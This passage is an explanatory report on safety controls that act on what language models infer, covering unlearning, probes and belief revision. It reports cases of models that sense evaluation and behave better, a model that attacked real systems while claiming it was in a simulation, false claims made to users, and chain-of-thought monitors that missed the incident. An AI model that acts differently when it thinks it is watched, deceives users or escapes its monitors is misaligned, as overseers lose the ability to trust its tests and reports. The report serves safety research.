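# Safety mechanisms that trigger on what a model infers rather than what it does

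## What does it mean for a safety mechanism to act on a model's conclusions?

Most safety mechanisms for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, are action-level controls, which act on what a model outputs or does. For example, a filter might block an answer that contains instructions for a weapon, or a permission check might stop an agent (a model that can run commands as well as write) from deleting files. A smaller group, belief-level controls, acts earlier, on what a model knows, represents or concludes. Some of these delete a fact from the model or remove a concept from its internal workings. Others raise an alarm when the model appears to have reached a certain conclusion, or train it not to draw that inference.

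The two kinds of control can give opposite verdicts on the same behaviour. The AI company Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a safety report published with the model, describes a test in which the model spent many simulated months talking with a user who had come to depend on it heavily. The model handled this well, declining to make the user's major life decisions when asked and repeatedly pointing the user back towards a therapist and the people around them. Neither side of the conversation mentioned grading. But when Anthropic translated some of the model's internal states into text, the translations described the exchange as a "reward-model scoring example" and as a synthetic conversation under evaluation. The model's written reasoning considered whether the exchange was a roleplay or a consistency test only briefly, and much later.

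An action-level control would pass this model because its replies were fine. A belief-level control designed to detect the conclusion "this is a test" would flag it, because behaving well when it thinks it is being graded is weaker evidence of how the model behaves with real users. Both verdicts are defensible. The model might well treat a real user the same way, and Anthropic did not consider the pattern a sign of significant misalignment. The readings also came from an early snapshot of the model, and the translation method makes mistakes.

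### Where a conclusion can sit

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. They stay fixed while people use the model, and they hold whatever it learned from its training text, though nobody can simply look up a fact in them. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes what happens when someone enters "New Orleans is in". The model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers. A long chain of computations called layers then reworks these lists, known as activations, and carries information from earlier words to later ones. The model uses the last list to compute a probability for every possible next word, high for "Louisiana" and low for "banana". A fact stored in the weights thus appears briefly in the activations and then in the output.

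Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or take an action such as running a command. Each new word of the reasoning draws on the words already written. A model can form a conclusion like "this is a test" from the prompt, even if that conclusion isn't stored in its weights, and it may or may not write the conclusion down.

These places can hold conflicting conclusions. In a coding session where it could not run code, the early snapshot of Mythos 5.1 told a user that one version of a game program had won decisively in its runs. The text that Anthropic decoded from the activations at that point described an invented experiment. On a test of honesty under pressure, Mythos 5.1 recognised in its chain of thought that some claims were false, such as the claim that the moon landing was faked, but asserted them in its answers anyway because the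 operator had instructed it to and it judged the harm to be low.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced the decoding method used in these examples. One copy of the model turns an activation into text. Another copy tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone, and training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation resembles the original. A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the text is a true explanation, and the texts sometimes contain details that appear nowhere in the conversation. Anthropic therefore reads them for recurring themes and tries to corroborate its findings by other means.

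### What "belief" means here

In this report, a model believes a proposition, or has concluded it, when it treats the proposition as true in its later reasoning or behaviour, whether or not it says so. This does not imply that the model has a mind or experiences anything. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, use nearly the same definition, in which a model believes a fact if it behaves as if it does.

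Some researchers object that a system which only predicts the next word cannot know anything. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth at least some of the time because doing so helps. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that language models may have nothing worth calling a belief. On their account, an internal representation counts as a belief to the degree that it is accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects and used by the model in deciding what to output. The last requirement probably matters most for safety, because if a model has an internal mark for "true" but ignores it, controlling that mark will not control the model's output.

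The simplest way to find out what a model believes is to ask it. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) takes an approach close to the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's, on which a model believes something if it consistently says so when asked directly. This behaviour is easy to measure, but also easy to train into a model without changing much else. Sutradhar and Roger ran into this problem when they rewarded a model for acting on a false fact in its prompt without naming the prompt as the source. The model's measured rate of belief went up, but they warn that training against the measure made it harder to trust, so they also read the model's activations.

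To judge whether a model believes a fact, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, look for more than consistent answers. They check whether the model uses the fact in tasks that touch on it only indirectly, whether it holds on to the fact under challenge, and whether its activations resemble those for genuine knowledge. For example, one check for a model trained on documents in which cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F is to have it write code for a smart oven and look at the temperature. A single model can pass one check and fail another. After similar training on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, a model used that law to solve physics problems but identified the claim as false when the researchers asked it to critique a text that made it. Belief in this sense comes in degrees and varies with the setting.

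What a model writes about its beliefs can mislead, even in its private reasoning. During a cybersecurity exercise, Claude Mythos 5, an earlier Anthropic model, was told that it had no internet access. A misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet, and it uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Throughout, it wrote in its chain of thought that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first took this to be what the model believed, but in its later assessment of four such incidents, it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model said.

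The evidence that changed its view came from resampling, in which researchers restarted the model at chosen points in the transcript and edited its context. When they made it clearer that the setting was real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do real harm, but it went on attacking much as before. Only unambiguous proof made it stop. By the working definition, then, "this is a simulation" was at most a half-held conclusion, since most of the behaviour did not depend on it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which followed a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, similarly reports that the same model frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people.

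### Where the main mechanisms act

Unlearning changes a trained model's weights so that the model behaves as if it had never learned certain material, such as a private person's medical history or the steps for making a pathogen more dangerous. If unlearning succeeds, the model doesn't produce that material, so an output filter has none of it to block.

Concept erasure transforms a model's activations so that a chosen concept can no longer be read from them, without changing what the weights store. Herrmann and Levinstein's example of automated job interviews suggests a use for it. A model might rely on a candidate's race or gender but justify its recommendation on different grounds, and a check of those stated grounds would find nothing wrong.

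A probe also uses the model's activations but doesn't change them. It is a simple classifier that detects one property, such as whether the model represents its situation as a test. People decide what should happen when it fires, for example a log entry, a block or an alert to a human reviewer.

Refusal of inferences acts while the model reasons. Developers train or instruct the model not to draw a certain kind of conclusion, such as who wrote an anonymous text, even when the prompt contains all the clues. The model keeps the ability to draw that conclusion, and an outsider may find it hard to tell whether it declined to work out the name or worked it out and didn't reveal it.

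The border between belief-level and action-level control is not perfectly sharp. Monitors that read the chain of thought can fall on either side, depending on whether they look for planned actions, such as "I will now delete the logs", or conclusions, such as "nobody is watching".

### Why act on conclusions at all

Some conclusions do harm once a model holds or shares them. To block a dangerous recipe, a filter has to recognise it in every language, code and paraphrase that a determined user can think of. This filtering is unnecessary if the model does not know the recipe. The same is true of private facts, which a model can leak while answering another question.

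Other conclusions matter because of what the model does next, and the best-studied case is the belief that someone is testing it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then took the forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs instead of 34%. The line made little difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (53% instead of 57%). peralice calls the result tentative, as it came from a couple of days' work on a single environment. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model's reasoning. Covert behaviour rose when they removed the model's thoughts about being evaluated and fell when they inserted such thoughts.

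A test is less informative if a model behaves better because it suspects it is being tested, and a monitor that reads only the model's words will often miss that suspicion. When Anthropic tested whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, it found signs of suspicion in the decoded activations 16% of the time, though Claude never voiced it. It found the same signs on 26% of problems in a standard benchmark of programming skill, but in less than 1% of the real conversations it examined.

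It is less clear how much the suspicion changes behaviour. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguished evaluations from real use, and that the effects on behaviour had so far been modest. For the newer Mythos 5.2, its investigators linked test-awareness in the model's internals to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change. The objection is fair, because a suspicion that makes a model slightly more polite would call for very different controls from one that makes it stop cheating.

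A control that fires when the model reaches a conclusion, before it acts, could in principle also allow time for review. By the time anyone could have reviewed the PyPI upload, 15 systems had installed the package, and Mythos 5 had used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Deleting the package afterwards would not have undone that.

The same incident shows that acting on a model's conclusions gives early warning only if the mechanism interprets those conclusions correctly. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the incident, new ones that read the chain of thought for sabotage and recklessness missed it, because the model's references to a simulation led them to treat the incident as one too. The classifiers that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's released models would have stopped it.

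### Recall and re-derivation

A developer can block an action regardless of what the model has concluded. For example, an agent without permission to delete files cannot delete them. Conclusions are harder to block on their own, because the evidence for a conclusion usually still supports it even if a developer removes that conclusion from the model.

Suppose a developer wants a model to forget a private fact, that a certain woman was born in 1961. At first, the model can recall the year directly from its weights. Unlearning can stop this recall, so that the model says it does not know. But if the training data also included a local news item about her fortieth birthday party in 2001, a model that still remembers the item can re-derive her birth year by subtracting forty from 2001. If the developer removes that item too, the model might still work out the year from a school reunion or a retirement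 notice. A user could also paste the clue into the prompt, where no change to the weights will remove it.

Mythos 5.1 could not have recalled that the emotional-support conversation at the start was a test, because it had no stored fact about that particular conversation. If its activations were decoded correctly, it inferred this from the scenario. To prevent that inference by deleting knowledge, a developer would have to remove the model's general knowledge of what tests look like, which the model needs to help a teacher write one.

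A weak reasoner that can no longer recall a birth year, such as 1961, has effectively lost it, but a strong one may still be able to infer it from other facts. Even then, the deletion can help the people guarding the model, because inference takes time and may require written reasoning that a monitor can read. How well deletion works also depends on the fact. Truly deleting a random password once is enough because the model can't infer it from anything else it knows, whereas a birth year can be inferred from dozens of other facts.

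## Does unlearning remove a conclusion or only its direct recall?

Truly deleting even a random password from a language model is hard because the weights that encode it also encode other things. Developers therefore train the finished model a little further, with an objective that rewards forgetting it.

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, give the standard form of that objective. Training searches for the weights θ that make this sum as small as possible:

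L(θ) = forgetting loss(θ) + γ · retaining loss(θ)

A loss is a number that is high when the model does badly at some goal, and training adjusts the model's weights to lower it. The forgetting loss is low when the model no longer produces the material in the forget set, for example some passages about one private person. The retaining loss is low when the model handles the retain set, a sample of material it should keep, as well as it did before. The number γ sets how much the retaining loss counts relative to the forgetting loss. If γ is too small, the model loses much more than the target, and if it is too large, the model hardly forgets anything.

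### Three ways to make a model forget

Gradient ascent is the oldest and simplest of the common unlearning methods. Ordinary training lowers −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next in a text, while gradient ascent raises −log p on the texts in the forget set. If the forget set contains "She was born in 1961", each step makes "1961" a less likely continuation of "She was born in".

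−log p has no upper limit, so lowering the probability of "1961" from one in a million to one in a billion still improves the method's objective, and each such update disturbs weights that other knowledge depends on. Developers therefore usually add a retaining loss, and call the combination gradient difference. This doesn't always prevent the damage. In *CiPO* (Li, Chen and Ding, 2026), when the forget set was 5% of the data, the model's score on material it should have kept fell to zero with or without the retaining loss.

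Gradient ascent also doesn't specify what the model should say instead. *GUARD* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tracked where the probability went after gradient ascent made the correct words less likely. Most of it went to other specific words, and little went to phrases like "I don't know". So the model is likely to give the user a wrong birth year for the woman, such as 1958, in a fluent sentence.

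Negative preference optimization (NPO) adapts a technique for teaching models which answers people like. That technique normally trains on pairs of preferred and dispreferred answers, but NPO uses only dispreferred answers, which it takes from the forget set. Like related methods, it compares an answer's current probability with its probability under the original model and feeds the comparison into a logistic curve. The curve flattens as a forget-set answer becomes much less likely than it was, so lowering its probability further gains little. This ought to make NPO gentler than gradient ascent, but it can still do severe damage, as its results on reasoning models show.

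Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, works on the activations and leaves the output words alone. Its two loss terms are:

forgetting loss = average over forget-set texts x of ‖M(x) − c·u‖²

retaining loss = average over retain-set texts x of ‖M(x) − M₀(x)‖²

M(x) is the model's activations at one chosen middle layer when it processes the text x, and M₀(x) is the original model's activations at the same layer. The vector u points in a random direction, c is a number that sets its length, and ‖ ‖² is the squared distance between two lists of numbers. The first term moves the activations for every hazardous text towards the same meaningless point, so the later layers receive no useful information. The second term keeps the activations for ordinary text near their original values.

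Wang and colleagues applied RMU to two models and tested them on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. Accuracy fell from 62% to 31% on the smaller model and from 76% to 31% on the larger one, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. But neither of RMU's loss terms measures whether the facts have left the weights. A model could satisfy both perfectly by scrambling its activations whenever a certain topic comes up, while everything it knew about the topic stayed in its weights.

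### The model that never saw the material

These methods approximate a model retrained from scratch on everything except the forget set. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, call this the gold standard but note that it is often too expensive or practically impossible. They ask when a cheaper procedure can achieve the same result using only the trained model and the examples to forget, and they prove that in some cases no procedure can.

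Suppose a program learns a bank's lending rule by storing only the lowest income at which the bank ever approved a loan. One branch approved loans at incomes of 30, 40 and 50 thousand, and another at 30, 48 and 50 thousand, so the program learns the same rule, "30", at both. The customer with an income of 30 thousand then asks both branches to delete her record. Retraining without it would give 40 at the first branch and 48 at the second. An unlearning procedure that has only the rule "30" and the request "delete 30" gets the same inputs in both cases, so it must behave the same way and can't be right both times. To get the right answer, it would need the next-lowest income, which the program didn't store.

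Radić and colleagues use this to derive lower bounds on how much the result of such a procedure must sometimes differ from retraining. For one standard classifier, the hard-margin support vector machine, no fixed error bound holds across all datasets, even when only one example is deleted. They also calculate how much a model would have to store to make deletion possible. A threshold learner like the one at the bank normally stores one boundary point. To support deleting up to m examples, it needs on the order of m times as much information. In another of their constructions, the trained model is all zeros and so carries no information about its data, but correct deletion would require an amount of information that grows with the size of the dataset.

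It is unclear how much this matters for language models, because the proofs cover simple learners and Radić and colleagues leave contemporary architectures to future work. Large models memorise a lot of their training data, so they may hold enough information to avoid the impossibility result, if anyone can work out how to use it. The result is still relevant to plain gradient ascent, which uses only the forget set. Gradient difference and RMU get some extra information from their retain sets, though a small sample is a poor substitute for the full training data.

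The standard has a more basic limit than cost. A model retrained without the sentence "She was born in 1961" fully meets the standard, even if it can still work out the year from a news item about her fortieth birthday.

### Is the information still in the weights?

Even for facts that nobody could work out, a model that no longer gives the answer may still contain it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, wanted a test for whether unlearning removes the answer or only stops the model from giving it. They define removal by comparing the real world with a hypothetical one. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948, but a model could have been trained in a world where it was founded in 1949. If unlearning truly removes the founding year, it should be impossible to tell from the final weights which world the model came from.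 In information-theoretic terms, the mutual information between the final weights and the answer is zero.

Nobody can compute that for a real model, so Deeb and Roger measured something related. They collected facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of major twentieth-century events, and trained a model to unlearn all of them. Then they retrained the model on some of the facts and tested it on the rest. If the model can now recall the rest, those facts must have stayed in its weights, and the unlearning had only taught it to withhold facts of that kind.

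Deeb and Roger tested gradient difference, RMU and a third method that trains the model on wrong answers on Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. For facts the model had learned in its original training, at least 88% of the accuracy returned with every method. Weakening the retaining loss, which allows unlearning to do more damage to the model, usually didn't help. In one series, the model's accuracy on material it should have kept fell to 25%, yet the supposedly forgotten facts were still recoverable.

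The results were different for facts that the researchers had only just taught the model, which were random birth years for invented people. For two of the three methods, less than 35% of the accuracy came back. Guessing alone scores about 25%, so the model probably kept little hidden knowledge. For the third method, RMU, the recovery rate was high here too. Deeb and Roger suspect that late training changes a model only superficially and is easy to undo, but this explanation is tentative because they looked at one such dataset. Still, many benchmarks teach a model some invented facts and then try to remove them, and these may make unlearning look better than it is.

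This test gives stronger evidence when the facts return than when they don't. Their return shows that they were still in the model, but if they don't return, each may still be hidden in a different way, so that retraining on some does nothing to recover the others. To see how much this matters, Deeb and Roger built a model in which they knew the facts were hidden one by one. They put the facts into the first half of its layers and then unlearned them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the hidden facts rose from 35% after unlearning to 83% after the test, which is reassuring about the test, at least for this artificial kind of hiding.

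These results are from 2024 and cover that year's methods on a model that is now small and old. They still show that a model can stop giving an answer in every ordinary test while the answer remains in its weights.

### Copying the unlearned model into a fresh network

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can retain traces of a capability in its weights even when its behaviour doesn't reveal them. The researchers trained small models on English and Korean text, then tried to remove the Korean. For comparison, they trained a model on English alone, the gold standard for unlearning. They then trained a bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages until the two models behaved almost indistinguishably. When they later trained both on Korean, the originally bilingual model learned it much faster.

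They also trained a third network, with random starting weights, to reproduce the same English-only outputs. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. This third network had never contained any Korean, and it could learn only from its teacher's outputs.

Distillation, which means training one network to copy another's outputs, is already common, mainly because it makes models cheaper to run. Lee and colleagues therefore tried a practical version, in which they unlearned the Korean with an ordinary method and distilled the result into a fresh network. The copy kept the desired behaviour and resisted relearning far better than the unlearned network, in some cases nearly as well as a model that had never seen the material. The same held when they removed multiplication and division and kept addition and subtraction, although RMU did less well because the network being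 copied was itself mediocre.

Training a fresh copy of a large model takes a lot of computing, so Lee and colleagues also tested a compromise that partly overwrites the unlearned model's weights with random noise and then repairs the damage by distillation. More noise makes the forgetting more durable but requires more computing. At its strongest setting, the method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the computing and requiring labels for only 0.01% of the training data. On the WMDP questions, with a real model of 2 billion parameters, it also made relearning slower, but general knowledge fell by almost 5% and some rival methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers blame the small amount of text they could use for the repair.

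Distillation provides the best evidence in this literature that unlearning can remove stored knowledge rather than merely suppress it. But a capable reasoner that has lost multiplication and kept addition could still rebuild multiplication as repeated addition, no matter how much noise was added to the weights. The networks in these experiments were probably too small to do this.

### Models that think out loud

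All of this assumes a model that answers straight away. If a model writes out its reasoning first, removed material can appear in the reasoning as well as the answer, and the model has more opportunity to reconstruct it.

Wang and colleagues examined the chains of thought of the two reasoning models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, whose WMDP accuracy RMU had cut to 31%. A separate AI model classified each trace as irrelevant to the question, containing relevant facts or inferences, correctly ruling out a wrong option, or pointing to the right answer. RMU reduced the share of traces in the last three groups from 72% to 19.7% for the smaller model and from 86% to 31.2% for the larger. This is a large reduction, but the final answers alone would suggest that RMU had removed nearly all the relevant knowledge.

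Two simple fixes barely reduced the figure from 19.7%. Making the smaller model begin with an empty chain of thought reduced it to 18.9%, and penalising words such as "wait", which these models tend to use when they start reconsidering, reduced it only to 19.6%.

Unlearning also damaged reasoning. RMU reduced the larger model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 94% to 73%. NPO reduced that score to zero, along with the model's scores on another mathematics test and a test of graduate-level science. Li and colleagues similarly found that NPO reduced their model's score on grade-school arithmetic from 62% to zero. In both cases, the material to forget was unrelated to arithmetic.

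Wang and colleagues' remedy, R²MU, also applies RMU's forgetting loss to the chains of thought and adds worked mathematics problems to the material the model should keep. The share of traces with relevant content dropped to 1% on the smaller model and zero on the larger. The smaller model's average on the three reasoning tests returned to 52.6%, against 52.7% before unlearning, but was zero when the mathematics problems were left out.

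In *REDaCT*, Maccoby and Wang (2026) later found a problem with this apparent solution when they ran R²MU on a different task. On at least 95% of questions about the forgotten material, the chain of thought collapsed into repeated fragments and the model never reached an answer. Such a trace has no useful content, forbidden or otherwise. Any user can also tell from it which topics someone has tampered with.

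The different task was R-TOFU, which has become the usual benchmark here. Yoon, Jeung and No (2025) took 200 invented authors, with 20 questions about each, and had an AI model write a plausible chain of thought for every answer. They train a reasoning model on all of this data, then use an unlearning method to try to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of it. Two scores from 0 to 1 measure how thoroughly the facts have been removed, one for the model's answers and one for its reasoning.

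Yoon and colleagues' clearest result comes from a method that trains the model to answer "I don't know" but doesn't target its reasoning. When the model had to forget 1% of the data, the method scored 0.92 for forgetting in the answers and 0.08 in the reasoning. The model went through what it knew about the author and then said it didn't know. Gradient ascent on only the reasoning did better overall, with 0.57 for the answers and 0.46 for the reasoning, which suggests that the model had used its written reasoning to reach the answer. Yoon and colleagues also trained a model to reason its way to an honest-sounding "I don't know", which scored 0.68 for the answers and 0.53 for the reasoning.

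The benchmark has problems. Because the authors in it are invented, the model learns about them only in a late round of training. Deeb and Roger found that forgetting is unrealistically easy in that case. Li and colleagues found that the model Yoon and colleagues had released as the common starting point scored zero on grade-school arithmetic before any unlearning, so they trained a replacement. Maccoby and Wang think the original scoring can be misleading and use their own.

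### Replacing the reasoning

Gradient ascent does not specify how a model should reason and respond when someone asks about forgotten material, and three methods from 2026 address this gap.

CiPO, the method of Li and colleagues, trains a model to replace the knowledge it should forget with something false. The model makes up a wrong answer to each question in the forget set and writes a coherent chain of thought leading to it, then is trained to prefer this version to its current response. Li and colleagues chose this over refusal because a consistent "I don't know" can reveal that someone asked for a deletion. They also tested CiPO on facts about real public figures that the model had learned in its original training, which is a harder and more realistic test than facts about invented authors. Accuracy on the facts to forget fell from 80% to 32%, and the score for leaks in the reasoning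 fell from 0.79 to 0.44. The model kept its knowledge of the other facts. This is a decent result, but a leak score of 0.44 is far from "completely removing" the knowledge, the phrase used in the paper's abstract. The model also now makes confident false statements about real people, which is an odd drawback for a privacy method.

GUARD, from Yan and colleagues, replaces the reasoning with a refusal that reads naturally. Another AI model rewrites each revealing chain of thought so that it becomes uncertain and ends with a polite "I don't know", and training then builds this behaviour into the weights. On the 1% task, GUARD scored 0.83 for the answers and 0.63 for the reasoning. On the 5% task, the average over three reasoning tests was 0.47, compared with 0.48 before. Rephrased questions, pressure and repeated questioning lowered the forgetting scores only slightly. GUARD needs more computing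 than simpler methods, a second model to do the rewriting, and careful monitoring to decide when to stop training.

It is doubtful that GUARD removes much knowledge. Yan and colleagues used the same procedure on harmful requests, and 230 rewritten examples raised the smaller model's rate of safe responses from 45% to 96%. Those examples can hardly have deleted all the knowledge behind the unsafe answers. More likely they taught the model to decline, and the same may well be true for questions about the invented authors.

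REDaCT, from Maccoby and Wang, does not change the model's weights. A small classifier reads the model's reasoning sentence by sentence. At the first sentence that reveals forgotten material, the system cuts the text off, inserts a short learned signal that steers the model towards a refusal, and lets the model continue. It checks the new text and the answer in the same way. The answers never contained the forgotten facts, the reasoning scored between 0.98 and 1.00, and the model's usefulness elsewhere barely changed. Responses to questions about forgotten material took 5.9% longer, and other responses took 0.8% longer.

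All three papers report results for R-TOFU's 1% task on the same 8-billion-parameter base model, so their scores look comparable. All three also report results for R²MU, which can be compared across the papers to check whether they are.

| Paper | Own method: answers | Own method: reasoning | R²MU: answers | R²MU: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
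| Yan and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Maccoby and Wang | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

R²MU scores 0.46 for the reasoning in one paper and 1.00 in another. The papers differ in how they prepare the model and how strongly they apply R²MU, and Maccoby and Wang also score the results differently. The table therefore doesn't show that REDaCT forgets twice as well as CiPO. Comparing each method with R²MU within the same paper is fairer. By that comparison, CiPO makes the model forget somewhat more than R²MU does, REDaCT about as much, and GUARD clearly less. However, the model's text stays readable with GUARD, while with R²MU it mostly becomes unreadable.

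### Does REDaCT count as unlearning?

Maccoby and Wang call REDaCT an unlearning framework, but they also describe it as "an inference-time mitigation rather than parameter-level deletion". The second description is accurate, because unlearning changes the model's weights and REDaCT doesn't. In their timing test on 400 questions about authors the model was meant to forget, the classifier found at least one revealing sentence for every question. The model still had the information and began to write it before REDaCT intervened. REDaCT is therefore an action-level control, because it filters what the model writes, even though that text is reasoning.

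This may be good enough for a company that runs its model on its own servers and shows users only the finished text, and it avoids the damage that unlearning does to the rest of the model. But it offers no protection if someone obtains the weights. It is also awkward for a person with a legal right to have their data deleted, because the weights still hold the data and the company has now trained a second model to recognise it.

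The behaviour isn't quite that of a model that never learned the material, either. Such a model would guess, but REDaCT produced a refusal for every question in the forget set.

Maccoby and Wang acknowledge that checking sentence by sentence has another weakness, since the classifier may have more trouble locating material that the model spreads over several sentences. They tested indirect questions, each built around facts that several of the original answers share. No response revealed the forbidden information, though the reasoning score on the 1% task fell to 0.92. But a model that works out a birth year might write one sentence about a party in 2001 and another about a fortieth birthday. Each sentence is harmless by itself, and a filter that checks only for the forbidden fact has nothing to catch until the model does the subtraction.

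### Remembered or worked out?

When a fact turns up in an unlearned model's reasoning, the model may have recalled it because the unlearning was incomplete, or it may have re-derived it from information that nobody tried to remove. None of these tests can distinguish recall from re-derivation.

Deeb and Roger deliberately used facts that are practically impossible to guess, so any the model recovered had to come from memory. Their test therefore measures only recall, not whether a model can re-derive what was removed.

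The tests on reasoning models don't separate recall from inference. Wang and colleagues' second group of traces covers "additional factual or inferential knowledge", so it includes both remembered facts and fresh inferences. Ruling out a wrong option also counts as a leak, although a student who has taken a general biology course could often do that for a question they had never seen. In R-TOFU, the AI judge gives its worst mark for forgetting when the reasoning shows that the model either retained the answer or reconstructed it.

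Some of what looks like memory is surely guesswork, because answers about authors resemble each other and the questions contain hints. Yoon and colleagues measured the word overlap between models' answers and the correct ones. It was 0.40 for a model never trained on the invented authors and 0.74 for the model that was. An unlearned model that scores 0.40 may therefore retain nothing about them, and a method that pushes the score well below 0.40 has made the model behave differently from one that never learned the material.

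One finding suggests that some models recall supposedly unlearned answers rather than deriving them. Yoon and colleagues tested the same models with long reasoning and with little or none. Some models that seemed to have forgotten the answers when they reasoned at length revealed them when they reasoned little or not at all. They had little chance to work the answers out, so the answers most likely came straight from the weights. The same may not be true of answers in the long reasoning traces. The models in these studies are weak reasoners by current standards, so a stronger one would presumably derive more.

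A better test would put the same questions to a model trained without the material and also examine its reasoning. That model's correct answers could come only from inference or luck, so only the additional correct answers from the unlearned model would count as memory. If Wang and colleagues' model remembered which option was right, a more thorough method such as distillation might have removed that memory, but if it inferred the answer from ordinary biology, the developer would have to start removing the biology as well.

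## What else must be removed for one conclusion to stay removed?

To remove a conclusion from a model permanently, a developer has to find the facts that support it and decide which of those to remove too. This is clearest when the conclusion necessarily follows from those facts.

*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with an invented family. A developer wants to remove from a model the fact that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child. The model also contains the facts that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father. In these invented families, unlike real ones with stepchildren, a husband's children are always his wife's children too, so anyone who gets those two facts from the model can work out that Wyatt is Camila's child.

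The deductive closure of a set of facts is everything that follows from them under given rules, including the facts themselves. To compute it, one applies the rules, adds whatever comes out, and repeats until nothing new appears. Deleting only the fact about Camila's child doesn't take it out of the closure, because the rule puts it straight back. Wu and colleagues call this superficial unlearning. If K is the set of facts the model knew, U the set it has lost and R the set of rules, then deep unlearning requires that

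target ∉ closure(K − U, R)

In the example, the developer has to delete only one other fact along with the target, either the marriage or the paternity. Wu and colleagues call a set of deletions minimal if making only some of them would leave the target deducible.

When the model knows more facts about the family, more of them have to be deleted. If it also knows that Xavier's wife is Camila, deleting "Camila's husband is Xavier" achieves nothing, because the deleted fact still follows from the remaining one. Deleting the fact that Xavier is Wyatt's father fails in the same way if the model knows that "Xavier's child is Wyatt". Wu and colleagues' procedure for finding a minimal set therefore works backwards from the target. It lists every combination of facts that implies the target, picks a random fact to delete from each combination that is still intact, and then treats each picked fact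 as a new target. At the end it restores any fact it can without letting the model infer the original target again. For more than half of the facts in their dataset, different random picks produced between 6 and 17 different minimal sets, and removing a single fact could require removing more than ten.

### Giving up a belief

Philosophers and computer scientists worked on this problem long before language models existed. *On the logic of theory change* (Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, 1985) sets out the standard theory of contraction, the removal of one belief from a larger body of beliefs. Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier studied changes in legal codes, where repealing one provision achieves little if the others still imply it.

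Contraction starts from a belief set K, which already contains everything that follows from it, and returns a smaller set K ÷ p that does not contain the unwanted belief p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) lists six basic postulates for it. Four are fairly easy to accept:

- Closure: K ÷ p contains everything that follows from it.
- Inclusion: K ÷ p contains nothing that was not in K.
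- Vacuity: if K did not contain p, nothing changes.
- Extensionality: two logically equivalent wordings of p give the same result.

The success postulate requires that K ÷ p, the beliefs left after removing p, not imply p unless p is a logical truth. The recovery postulate, which is the most disputed, requires that adding p back restore every belief that went with it. It is meant to keep the losses small, but it can give odd results. Suppose a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then finds out that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. If a reliable source later confirms that she had a child, recovery would bring back the son and the daughter as well. In unlearning this would be a defect, because a model might forget who Wyatt's father is to forget that Wyatt is Camila's child, then recover the father's identity as soon as a user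 mentioned that Wyatt is her child.

These postulates allow more than one result. A remainder is a part of K that does not imply p but would if anything else from K were added. If the marriage and the paternity are the only supporting facts, and the developer treats the family rule as fixed, there are two remainders, one with each fact. Alchourrón and colleagues propose partial meet contraction, which selects the "best" remainders and keeps only what they have in common. Selecting one remainder keeps either the marriage or the paternity, and selecting both removes both facts.

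Choosing the best remainders requires a value judgment. Gärdenfors later proposed ranking beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry, so that a law of nature would normally outrank a single observation. This helps little with Camila's family, where each supporting fact also concerns someone who may never have asked for a deletion. Fernández–Duque, Nepomuceno–Fernández and colleagues (2018) face the same difficulty in *Forgetting complex propositions*, which studies an agent that forgets whether a compound statement is true. The agent must also lose information about the statement's parts, and there is no unambiguous way to choose which. Their logic therefore considers every minimal way of forgetting and accepts a result only if it holds in all of them.

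A variant called kernel contraction most closely matches what an unlearning method has to do. It works on a list of basic beliefs instead of everything that follows from them. A kernel is a minimal set of beliefs that implies p, and kernel contraction removes at least one belief from every kernel.

The exception for logical truths matters in practice. "Wyatt is Camila's child or he isn't" follows without any facts, so deleting facts can't prevent a model from inferring it. Many mathematical results come close to this. For example, a mathematical weakness in a published cipher follows from the cipher's design and ordinary mathematics. A developer could delete the design from the model, but a user could paste it into the prompt, and the model could then find the weakness if it were good enough at mathematics.

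### Forgetting a word instead of a fact

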